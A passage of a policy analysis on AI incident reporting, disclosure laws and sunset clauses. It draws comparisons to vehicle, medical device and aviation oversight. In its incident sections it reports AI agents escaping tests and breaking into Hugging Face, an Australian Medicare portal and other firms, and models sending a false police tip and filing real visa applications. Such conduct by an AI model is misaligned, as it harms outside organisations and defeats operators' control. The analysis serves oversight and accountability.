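Trade secrecy is a better reason to protect the records behind an error rate, which may expose a company's methods or its customers' business, than to withhold the rate itself, which reveals little about how a program works. Stein and Dunlop suggest sharing sensitive information only with particular regulators, who would need to build the capacity to handle it. Officials could inspect the records on the company's secure computers and take away only the results. The public would then depend on the officials' skill, and New York's experience shows that officials can overlook problems even in public documents.

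Companies may also avoid measuring because the results could be used against them in court. *Null Compliance* notes that American employers have no safe harbour, a legal protection that would stop a city-required audit from creating liability elsewhere. With such protection, more employers might publish bad results, but applicants treated unfairly by the tool could lose the best evidence for a lawsuit. A narrower reform would have auditors send every result directly to the city, so that employers could no longer withhold unfavourable ones from it.

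## Does incident reporting reveal failures?

Doctronic's monthly figures show Utah how often physicians disagree with the AI, but they are a poor way to learn about a single dangerous event, such as an attacker manipulating the system into renewing the wrong drug. An incident report starts from the event itself and can explain what happened, in what order, and which safeguards failed, none of which a rate shows.

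Many AI incidents occurred in 2026. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the research group GovAI, lists how the public learned of them: from independent researchers, voluntary disclosures by AI companies, firms that rogue agents had broken into, and government evaluators. The list does not include mandatory reports, although several jurisdictions require them. Such reports are mostly confidential, so regulators may know of incidents that the public doesn't. But California officials said that the state's law did not require a report of the year's best-known incident, the breach of Hugging Face.

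### What the laws require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover companies that develop the most powerful models. The EU's AI Act has separate incident-reporting duties for providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" and for providers of high-risk systems such as hiring software.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU, general-purpose models | EU, high-risk systems |
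|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Enforceable since August 2026 | December 2027 or August 2028, with the other high-risk duties |
| Trigger | "Critical safety incident" | Essentially the same | "Serious incident" | "Serious incident" |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | 15 days; 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure |
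| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable public authority | Office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | National market surveillance authority |
| Publication | Yearly anonymised summary | Yearly report by the office | None required | None required |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Set by each member state |

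The triggers matter more than the deadlines. California counts four kinds of event as a critical safety incident:

- Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
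- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Only the fourth can apply before anyone suffers harm. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that no "breakout", in which an AI agent escapes the limits its operator set, has clearly met this definition. An Illinois law with essentially the same definition also takes effect in 2027.

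The EU's definition is broader but vaguer. According to DLA Piper (2025), an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies have complained that they can't build a reporting process around terms the Act barely explains. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) describes how the Commission tried to clarify these terms for high-risk systems.

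No general US federal law requires AI companies to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, describe other laws that cover some incidents. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. A company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public if the behaviour doesn't lead to such an incident or breach.

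### The Hugging Face incident under these laws

When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, they injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage, which rules out three of California's four reporting triggers. The fourth comes closest because the agents evaded OpenAI's controls, but it also requires that they deceived the company in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California's officials therefore seem to have read the law reasonably, and the legislators set a threshold that excludes a break-in at another company by agents their developer could not contain.

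OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta write that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover the attack, because it caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

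A second dispute is whether the reporting duty covers unreleased models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Zhang Ying, writing for the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu, 2026), points out that the duty may not apply to an internal model that the company never meant to release. An unreleased model caused most of the damage at Hugging Face. If this reading is right, a company has no duty to report while it tests its strongest models with the fewest safeguards.

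Despite the uncertainty, the AI Office has requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered about their agents' break-ins insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's case involved unauthorised access to three outside organisations. A request for information is an early step, and the AI Office has not said that either company broke the law.

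The same caution applies to a later case involving RubyGems, a service that distributes Ruby software. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal incident report. The AI Office already knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Not filing a report would violate the Act only if the incident was serious enough, and the Act doesn't make that threshold clear.

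A company that is unsure whether to report an incident can report it. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission has published a reporting template and says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This makes over-reporting less risky, although a candid report could still help someone who later sues the company.

### Late discovery and late notice

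In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach before emailing a general public inbox.

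On these dates, OpenAI took roughly two months to discover the breach and another month to tell the government. Had they applied, California's 15-day limit would have cut the second delay by about half, and New York's 72-hour limit would have cut it to three days. Neither would have shortened the first delay, because every deadline in the table starts when the company learns of the incident. A company that seldom checks its agents' activity can therefore overlook an incident for months without missing a deadline.

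In July one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. An even larger share of this delay, nearly all of it, came before detection, and only better monitoring could have shortened that part. A reporting law could help indirectly by requiring companies to look for incidents, or by counting the reporting deadline from when they should have noticed one.

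OpenAI has apologised to Australia, saying it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. A short warning followed by a fuller report would have given the portal's operators a chance to check their own systems, although early accounts are often wrong and a false alarm wastes the recipient's time. Google took longer to tell the public about a similar incident. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months after its Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and disclosed it only after The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

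By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The list is much more informative than the mandatory system has been. It shows that the Hugging Face incident was not a one-off, and other companies can compare the cases with their own. But like METR's catalogue, the list can't show how often agents misbehave, because OpenAI chose which cases to include, months after most of them happened.

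### Failures that do no damage

A law that requires reports only after harm occurs covers only the failures that got past every safeguard and, by chance, caused harm. Suppose AI agents across the industry escape their isolation 40 times a year, and each escape has a 2% chance of causing harm serious enough to report. Regulators would then receive no reports in 45% of years (0.98⁴⁰), even though isolation had failed 40 times in each.

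Regulators would also struggle to tell from harm reports alone whether a repair had worked. If better isolation halved the number of escapes, near-miss reports would fall from about 40 a year to about 20, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. Harm reports would fall from 0.8 a year to 0.4, and regulators would need about two decades to recognise the change. These estimates assume that companies notice and report every escape. If companies report only some, near-miss reports could fall because companies have become less candid.

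Near misses also offer a chance to act before harm occurs, so *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts as incidents both events that caused harm and events that could have. The OpenAI staff who saw agents reach the internet without permission in late May had about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but none of the laws in the table would clearly have required them to tell anyone.

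### Crash reports for automated vehicles

NHTSA has used a lower reporting threshold for driverless cars since 2021. Its Standing General Order requires manufacturers and operators to report crashes if an automated driving system was in use shortly beforehand, including many crashes where nobody was hurt. The agency publishes most of the data.

The reports have revealed faults. In May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo after incidents that included low-speed collisions with gates and chains. A year later Waymo recalled about 1,200 vehicles because of these collisions, although none had injured anyone. A series of minor collisions with chains suggests, as a single one would not, that the software doesn't recognise them. It might also miss other thin obstacles, such as a cable across a cycle path.

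A report can also omit the most important fact. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise driverless car, which struck her and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA, as the order required, but left out the dragging, so NHTSA needed other evidence to learn of it. Cruise later agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty and a further $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of filing a false report.

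Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses but hit nobody, so there was no crash to report, even under an order with a low reporting threshold. An order that also covered near misses could have required a report of any pass of a bus with its stop arm out, starting with the one Waymo's own monitoring detected on 22 September.

NHTSA loosened the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the more serious crashes, and need not report minor crashes of driverless cars that do less than $1,000 of property damage. The change reduces paperwork, and the agency still learns of serious crashes sooner than it would through any complaint system. But some collisions with chains would probably fall below the new limit, so the agency would lose some reports in which it might have found patterns.

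The order doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drove, so the crash counts can't be converted into crash rates unless a company publishes its mileage, as Waymo does. Companies also differ in how much their vehicles record. A car that transmits data after every impact can produce more reports than one whose maker hears about a crash only when the owner complains, even if the second car is more dangerous.

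### Reports on medical devices

The FDA's rules for medical devices already cover near misses. A manufacturer must report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, and also any malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. The manufacturer usually has 30 days to report, or five working days if the danger calls for urgent action. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, while individual doctors and patients can choose whether to report. The FDA publishes the reports in a searchable database.

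Even so, the system reveals little about AI failures. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined reports on about 950 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2010 and 2023. They concluded that the reporting system was insufficient for judging whether such devices are safe and effective. The system is much better suited to a device that breaks, such as a pump that stops, than to software that becomes less accurate because a hospital's patients differ from those it was tested on.

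A radiologist who finds a bleed that a brain scan program failed to flag may correctly conclude that this one miss isn't a malfunction, since every such program misses some. If the program missed more bleeds than its maker told the FDA, only routine data collection would show it. Making near misses reportable too doesn't help when the people present can't recognise them.

In one respect, incident reporting suits AI agents better than it suits the scan program. An agent that breaks into another company's server has plainly done something it shouldn't, and a single report can describe it.

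### Aviation's confidential reports

People who want AI companies to report near misses usually cite aviation. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the approach in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had passed the warning on to TWA's.

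The FAA and NASA responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. It works in four steps:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker describes an unsafe event or situation to NASA.
2. NASA's analysts read the report and, if necessary, call the reporter back for details.
3. They remove names and other identifying details.
4. NASA adds reports to a public database and sends alerts about urgent hazards to the FAA and others who can fix them.

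NASA runs the scheme because it has no power to punish anyone. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty, although it may still record the violation. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. The scheme has received more than two million reports.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, grew out of the same idea. Its founder credits much of aviation's safety record to recording and analysing past failures, but acknowledges that AI differs from aviation in important respects. One difference is that a pilot can report to NASA without asking the airline, whereas the proposed AI schemes mostly rely on the company to report. In May, an OpenAI team saw the agents' message board, but its discovery never reached the leaders who later restarted the tests. A confidential channel for individuals might have suited that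 team.

Aviation's record also shows that reports don't prevent accidents unless someone acts on them. In November 2018, after the Lion Air crash, a Boeing 737 MAX captain used NASA's scheme to complain that the flight manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". Other American pilots reported that the aircraft had pitched down unexpectedly. Those events probably did not involve MCAS, since they happened with the autopilot on, but the captain was right that the manual lacked information. The MAX stayed in service, and another one crashed in Ethiopia four months later.

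### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI wants lawmakers to change the American state laws and the EU's rules in seven ways:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to identify which agent was responsible.
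5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early, candid reports by trying out safe harbours, which limit the legal consequences of reporting.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The second recommendation would remove most of the legal doubt about Hugging Face, and the fourth and fifth would make it easier to trace an attack. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion four days before OpenAI's investigators connected it with their own agents. The drawbacks are that preserving more data means keeping more of what users typed, and that identifying agents reliably could make it easier to track the people who use them.

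Near-miss reporting needs a trigger narrower than "something looked odd". Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and officials who received them all would be unable to pick out the important ones. In October 2026 three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published voluntary guidance that offers a narrower trigger. As Hoefer describes it, a "control incident" is one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. A near miss is an event that stopped short of this but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

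Under that definition, the late May sighting at OpenAI was probably a full control incident, because agents had already reached the internet without permission. Companies would still have to decide which actions are "significant", and they have an interest in deciding that few are. A regulator could reduce disputes by listing examples, such as any unauthorised connection from an isolated computer to the internet.

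Safe harbours are more contentious. Companies face a dilemma, Hoefer explains, because a candid report states what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which a plaintiff or prosecutor would also want to know. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. For voluntary schemes, it suggests a kind of bond, which developers pay up front and get back in instalments as long as they take part in good faith.

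A broad safe harbour could reward carelessness. A company might skimp on isolation, report each escape promptly, and leave the victims unable to sue. Aviation's narrower version spares a pilot the penalty for an honest mistake, but it doesn't protect crimes or accidents, and a passenger's family can still sue. An AI equivalent could waive fines for near misses that a company reports on time, while leaving it liable for damage to outsiders and for false reports like Cruise's. Companies would have less reason to hide the failures that regulators most need to hear about, and victims would lose nothing because the waiver would cover only incidents that harmed no one.

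Sharing lessons across the industry is risky because a precise account of how an agent escaped also shows how to repeat the escape. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls for timely notice to "the right sets of actors", which need not include the public. Limiting notice in this way makes sense for an unrepaired software weakness, but the case is much less convincing for withholding the number of incidents, their rough severity, or when the company found out.

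Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, propose combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones and reports from the public. The older systems support this. Through mandatory reports, NHTSA learned of a series of minor collisions that few people would have reported voluntarily. Pilots voluntarily report mistakes that no regulator could have known to ask about. Parents and bus cameras caught incidents that Waymo had no duty to report.

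### The White House's demand

Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) found that the White House's framework for powerful models, which officials showed to companies in early August, had no process for reporting incidents to the public.

The position hardened in October, when Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a real government website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, which had failed to load. The department processed none of the applications, and its systems were not compromised. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that disclosing and remedying such incidents was a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic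 disclosure*. The task force named no penalty or means of enforcement in its statement.

The task force's leaders also warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. They assigned Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force discussed no new laws or rules. It commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, and part of the report will cover "model control and accountability", according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

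In November the task force discussed how to encourage providers of critical infrastructure to describe attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the federal law supporting cybersecurity information sharing was due to expire in December. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's website, says instead that the task force urged agencies to limit, for at least 12 months, the liability of AI companies that report incidents. The difference matters because protecting an AI company may excuse the party whose safeguard failed, whereas protecting a power company that reports an attack encourages a victim to come forward.

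On 3 December the task force met the six companies that had signed a White House accord on AI: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters' *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. These commitments could help companies discover incidents sooner, which no reporting deadline does. But they remain voluntary, as The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026) points out, and none of the published dates concerns incident reports. The task force's 120 days end on 12 February 2027.

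## Do expiry dates and stop conditions force a second look?

The White House's task force has until February to finish its first round of work, but no company loses permission to run a model if the task force is late. A sunset clause does end a permission on a set date unless somebody renews it. The people who want to keep the permission then need a majority, whereas under an ordinary law the people who think a safeguard has failed need a majority to repeal the permission. This ought to help most when safeguards are assumed, because people have no reason to reopen a decision over a failure that nobody measures.

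An expiry date doesn't produce evidence. Suppose a regulator lets the medicine chatbot operate for two years. If a renewal takes six months to pass and the results take three months to analyse, all the evidence has to come from the first 15 months, so the pharmacists need to start checking answers early. The regulator should also say in advance what rate of wrong doses would rule out renewal, and what happens if the company doesn't report one. Unless missing figures count against renewal, a company that expects bad results is better off not measuring.

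Legislators sometimes let a permission expire. In 2001 the US Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act an expiry date at the end of 2005. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept renewing the other two until 2020, when they lapsed. Two more recent permissions, one from the EU and one from France, concern AI and came with formal duties to gather evidence before their expiry dates.

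### Scanning private messages in the EU

Some email and messaging services scan private messages for images of child sexual abuse and for grooming, in which an adult builds a relationship with a child to abuse them. In December 2020, EU rules on the confidentiality of communications began covering these services, which put the scanning in legal doubt. Regulation 2021/1232, adopted in July 2021, created a temporary exception that let companies keep scanning voluntarily. The exception was to end on 3 August 2024, by which time the EU hoped to have a permanent law.

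The companies use two main kinds of tool. Hash matching compares each image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. AI classifiers look for new abuse images and for conversations that resemble grooming. The regulation required companies to use the least intrusive technology available, keep errors to a minimum, have people oversee the process, and publish yearly figures, including the number of false positives (innocent material that a tool flags). The European Commission then had to report on whether the exception was proportionate, meaning whether the protection it gave children justified the intrusion into everyone's messages. As written, the law had both an expiry date and a way to gather the evidence for a decision.

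The request for more time came before the evidence. The Commission sent its first extension, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), to the other institutions on 30 November 2023, 19 days before it published its findings. Those findings, in the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2023), were thin. Five companies had supplied data, but for 2021 Google counted accounts, LinkedIn counted images and videos, and X counted suspended accounts that may have been anywhere in the world. Only LinkedIn said how much material from the EU it had scanned. No company gave separate error rates for its different tools, and most national governments missed the deadline for their own statistics. The Commission concluded that the data were insufficient to settle whether the exception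 was proportionate, but that there were "no indications that the derogation is not proportionate". (A derogation is an exception to a law.)

In response to the gaps, Birgit Sippel, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the file, proposed an extension of about a year and a standard form for the companies' figures, according to Agence Europe's *Voluntary search for online child sexual abuse material* (2024). She also proposed ending scanning for grooming, because the Commission had no data on whether it worked. She warned that the exception "must not become a permanent solution in disguise". Legislators agreed to extend the exception to 3 April 2026 and continued to allow scanning for grooming.

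The Commission adopted the standard form in November 2024. No company used it for its 2024 figures, and the companies argued that it had arrived too late in the year. The next report, the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), therefore contains error rates that nobody can compare:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What the company counted |
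|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | Items flagged by hash matching that human reviewers did not confirm |
| LinkedIn | 0 of 0 | 0 of 0 | Share of appeals that succeeded |
| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | Items restored after an appeal, as a share of all items acted on |
| Microsoft | None | None | Said it had too little data |
| Yubo, a social app | 20% | 13% | Cases flagged as grooming on which moderators took no action |

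Meta's error rate depends heavily on how it is calculated. In 2023 users appealed against its action on about 254,500 items, and Meta restored 11,600 of them, or 4.6%. Meta instead divided the 11,600 by all 3.6 million items it had acted on, which gives 0.32% but assumes that it was right every time nobody appealed. People whose holiday photos Meta removed by mistake are probably more likely to appeal than people who were sharing abuse images, so the true rate is probably between 0.32% and 4.6%, or about 12,000 to 164,000 items in one year.

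The Commission also cites an estimate, based on testing, that Microsoft's hash-matching tool PhotoDNA wrongly matches at most one image in 50 billion. Microsoft scanned about 21 billion items worldwide in 2023 and 2024, so it should have expected less than one false match at that rate. But it reversed decisions involving 34 items. Both figures can be right, because the test measured the matching, and the tool can correctly match a picture that people added by mistake to the list it checks against.

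None of these figures shows how much abuse the tools miss, because the only errors the regulation requires companies to report are false positives. Raw totals don't help much either, because abuse may have changed, or companies may have scanned fewer images and more conversations. The number of files in EU-related reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material fell from 5.24 million in 2022 to 2.65 million in 2024, while grooming reports rose from about 7,700 to 106,000. The companies also gave the Commission no information on whether they had used the least intrusive technology or carried out the required privacy assessments, both conditions of the permission.

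The Commission repeated, almost word for word, its conclusion of two years earlier that the data could not settle whether the exception was proportionate, but that nothing indicated it was disproportionate. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament and a longtime opponent of the scanning, calls this an argument from ignorance. He argues in *Chat control evaluation report* that legislators who suspend a fundamental right have to prove that they need to. He is right about the logic, because if the companies send no usable data, there will never be any indications of disproportion, however badly the scanning works.

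The European Data Protection Supervisor, which advises the EU's institutions on privacy, was also critical. Its *Opinion 7/2026 on the Proposal for a Regulation* (2026) noted the missing data "with serious concern" and called any extension without effective safeguards "highly problematic". The supervisor wanted a clear legal basis for the scanning and specific limits to prevent companies from monitoring people indiscriminately. National governments, by contrast, had agreed in November 2025 on a negotiating position that would make the exception permanent by deleting its expiry date.

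The Commission bases its case for the exception on what the scanning has achieved. It reports that governments identified thousands of children in the period and that companies removed millions of images, which spares victims from having strangers share pictures of their abuse. It also argues that setting a minimum number of rescued children would be inappropriate, which is a fair point about how to value a rescue but doesn't excuse the lack of a count of children found because of the scanning. The Commission can't say how many would have been found without it, because most national statistics don't record what led the police to them.

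### The lapse and the restoration

In March 2026 the sunset clause forced a second look, as supporters say such clauses do. On 11 March Parliament backed an extension by 458 votes to 103 (European Parliament, *Child sexual abuse online*). But it wanted the exception to end in August 2027 and to exclude messages with end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and recipient can read. The governments insisted on the Commission's version, which would have extended it unchanged to 2028. The talks failed, and on 26 March Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228 (European Parliament, *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, 2026). The exception expired on 3 April.

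Supporters had good reason to fear a gap. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images and gets them removed, points to the legal uncertainty of late 2020, when reports from EU accounts fell by 58% in 18 weeks. Its *EU Failure on Child Safety* (2026) stresses that fewer reports don't mean less abuse. The 2020 figure is strong evidence that legal doubt reduces reporting, although it can't show how many of the lost reports would have led the police to a child. The effect may have been smaller in 2026, because Google, Microsoft, Meta and Snapchat reaffirmed their commitment to voluntary detection on the day the law lapsed.

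The restoration in July shifted the burden to members who wanted to reject or change the text. The governments had adopted their own version, and at Parliament's second reading such a text passes unless a majority of all members, 360 of them, votes to reject or amend it. Members voted 314 to 276 for rejection, 46 votes short of that majority, according to the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive*. An amendment to the article that contains the expiry date also fell short, with 353 votes in favour and 254 against, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026).

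The digital rights group EDRi objects in *The Chat Control 1.0 saga* that this rule in effect counts absent members as supporters, and notes that more than 100 were absent from the last session before the summer. The rule is an ordinary part of EU lawmaking, but it meant the opponents needed the majority, whereas a sunset clause is meant to put that burden on supporters.

Parliament did win one substantial change, the exclusion of end-to-end encrypted messages from the new law. The law took effect on 31 July 2026 and expires on 3 April 2028, but its timetable repeats the old problem. The Commission must report by the end of January 2028, nine weeks before the law expires (Council of the EU, 2026). The companies' first figures are due in January 2027 and can cover only about five months of scanning under the new law. Their figures for 2027 are due on the same day as the Commission's report.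 The 2024 extension took five months from proposal to adoption, so the Commission will probably have to propose any further extension before it has this evidence.

### Algorithmic cameras in France

France passed a law in May 2023 that let the authorities test software that analysed live surveillance video, mainly for the 2024 Paris Olympics. The software alerted an operator when it detected any of eight kinds of event, including abandoned objects, people in closed areas, dangerous crowding and fires. The trial was to end on 31 March 2025.

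The Constitutional Council, which can review French laws before they take effect, approved the trial on 17 May 2023 because of the safeguards in the text. The authorities could use the software only at sporting, recreational and cultural events with a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm. The software could not use facial recognition or other biometric data, and it could only alert people, who would decide what to do. The Council added a stop condition requiring the prefect, the state's local representative, to end an authorisation immediately if the conditions that justified it no longer hold. Judges can assess most of these limits by reading the law, but only the trial could show whether operators would catch the software's mistakes.

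An evaluation committee chaired by Christian Vigouroux, a senior administrative judge, reported in early 2025 that the software's performance varied greatly with the operator, the position of the cameras and the task. The software was fairly good at spotting people in closed areas and people or vehicles going the wrong way. It was less consistent at measuring crowd density, and did badly with crowd movements and abandoned objects. At the national railway company, SNCF, it raised 270 alerts about abandoned objects, of which 62% were false and only 21 were useful.

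Staff therefore checked about 13 alerts for each useful one. That may be reasonable if a check takes a few seconds and the bag could contain a bomb. But to judge whether the software improved safety, the committee also needed to know how many abandoned bags it missed, and how many of the 21 the staff would have noticed anyway. Detection of rare events is even harder to assess, because a program that can't detect fires looks the same as one that can until a fire breaks out in front of the camera.

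The French Senate concluded that the results justified neither making the trial permanent nor abandoning it. Legislators first tried to extend it through a law on transport security, but in April 2025 the Constitutional Council struck out the extension because it had too little to do with the original bill. The trial's results played no part in that ruling. Parliament later revived the trial through the law on the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps. The bill set the new end date at 31 December 2027, more than two years before those Games, so using the software there will require another extension.

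### Why both were renewed without a clear answer

Neither law set a result that would end the permission. France could have required, for example, that at least one alert in five be useful. Detection of abandoned objects would then have failed, with only 8% of alerts useful, and legislators could have dropped that use while keeping the detection of people in closed areas. Without a pass mark, a mixed result gave everyone a reason to keep their original opinion.

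The EU's law also had no penalty for failing to provide evidence. Companies that ignored the standard form could keep scanning, and governments that sent no statistics could still vote on the renewal. Sippel's proposal to drop scanning for grooming would have changed that, because the companies and governments that wanted such scanning would have had to show that it worked.

The harm from ending a permission is also easier to picture than the harm from keeping it. Legislators who let the EU's exception lapse could expect blame for any child whose abuser the police missed. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations* reports that the head of Europol, the EU's police agency, expressed grave concern on the day of the vote. By comparison, a user whose private conversation a moderator reads by mistake may never find out. A short extension lets legislators avoid both kinds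 of blame, and they can easily repeat it.

Supporters of the renewals have a reasonable case. When a trial gives an unclear result, collecting more data is often the right response, and stopping would throw away what the authorities had learned about installing and running the system. French operators had only a few months of major events to learn from. A gap in the EU's exception could permanently harm a child, while another year of scanning does less harm to each person but affects many more people. The expiry dates also led to a standard form, the exclusion of encrypted messages and several public votes, none of which a permanent law would have guaranteed.

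An extension to gather more data makes sense only if the next period will produce better data than the last. In the EU, the second period produced the same conclusion as the first. Under a better renewal, each kind of scanning would continue only if companies supplied its error rate in the standard form by a date well before the vote. Permission for the others would end automatically. Legislators could still keep a useful tool that missed this requirement, but they would have to do so openly.

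### When California suspended Cruise

A stop condition can take effect before an approval expires. The medicine chatbot's alarm for wrong doses could go off in the first month of a two-year approval. A stop condition requires someone to take the measurement, a threshold that leaves little room for dispute, and a person with the power and willingness to act. Indonesia has the power to carry out its threat to block Grok again, but it has published no threshold for doing so. The recall query into Waymo's school bus fix may or may not lead to a further repair.

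California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could suspend a driverless car permit immediately if the cars posed an unreasonable risk or the company misrepresented safety information. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV only asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet. On 24 October, three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, it suspended Cruise's permits to drive without a human in the car. The suspension had no end date, and the DMV cited both danger and misrepresentation.

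According to the DMV, the video Cruise showed its officials the day after the crash stopped before the dragging, and the department learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the whole video to regulators but that poor internet connections had probably interfered. The staff knew about the dragging and did not mention it.

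The suspension took effect at once, and two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a crash, and its chief executive resigned. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

A human driver had caused the first impact, and a single crash is little evidence of whether Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers. If the DMV had relied only on the danger, Cruise could have argued that the department was depriving the city of a useful service because of one crash. Misrepresentation was a different kind of ground, because the DMV relied on Cruise for most of what it knew about the cars. Once the company had withheld the worst part of a crash, the department had reason to doubt everything else it had been told. Detection was the weak point, since the DMV might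 have left the permits in place much longer if another agency had not seen the footage.

### The FTC's order against Rite Aid

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of American stores from 2012 to 2020 to look for people it suspected of shoplifting. When the software reported a match, staff might follow the customer, search them or call the police. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that the system had produced thousands of false matches, and that these were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. In one case, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy before using it or tracked its false matches afterwards.

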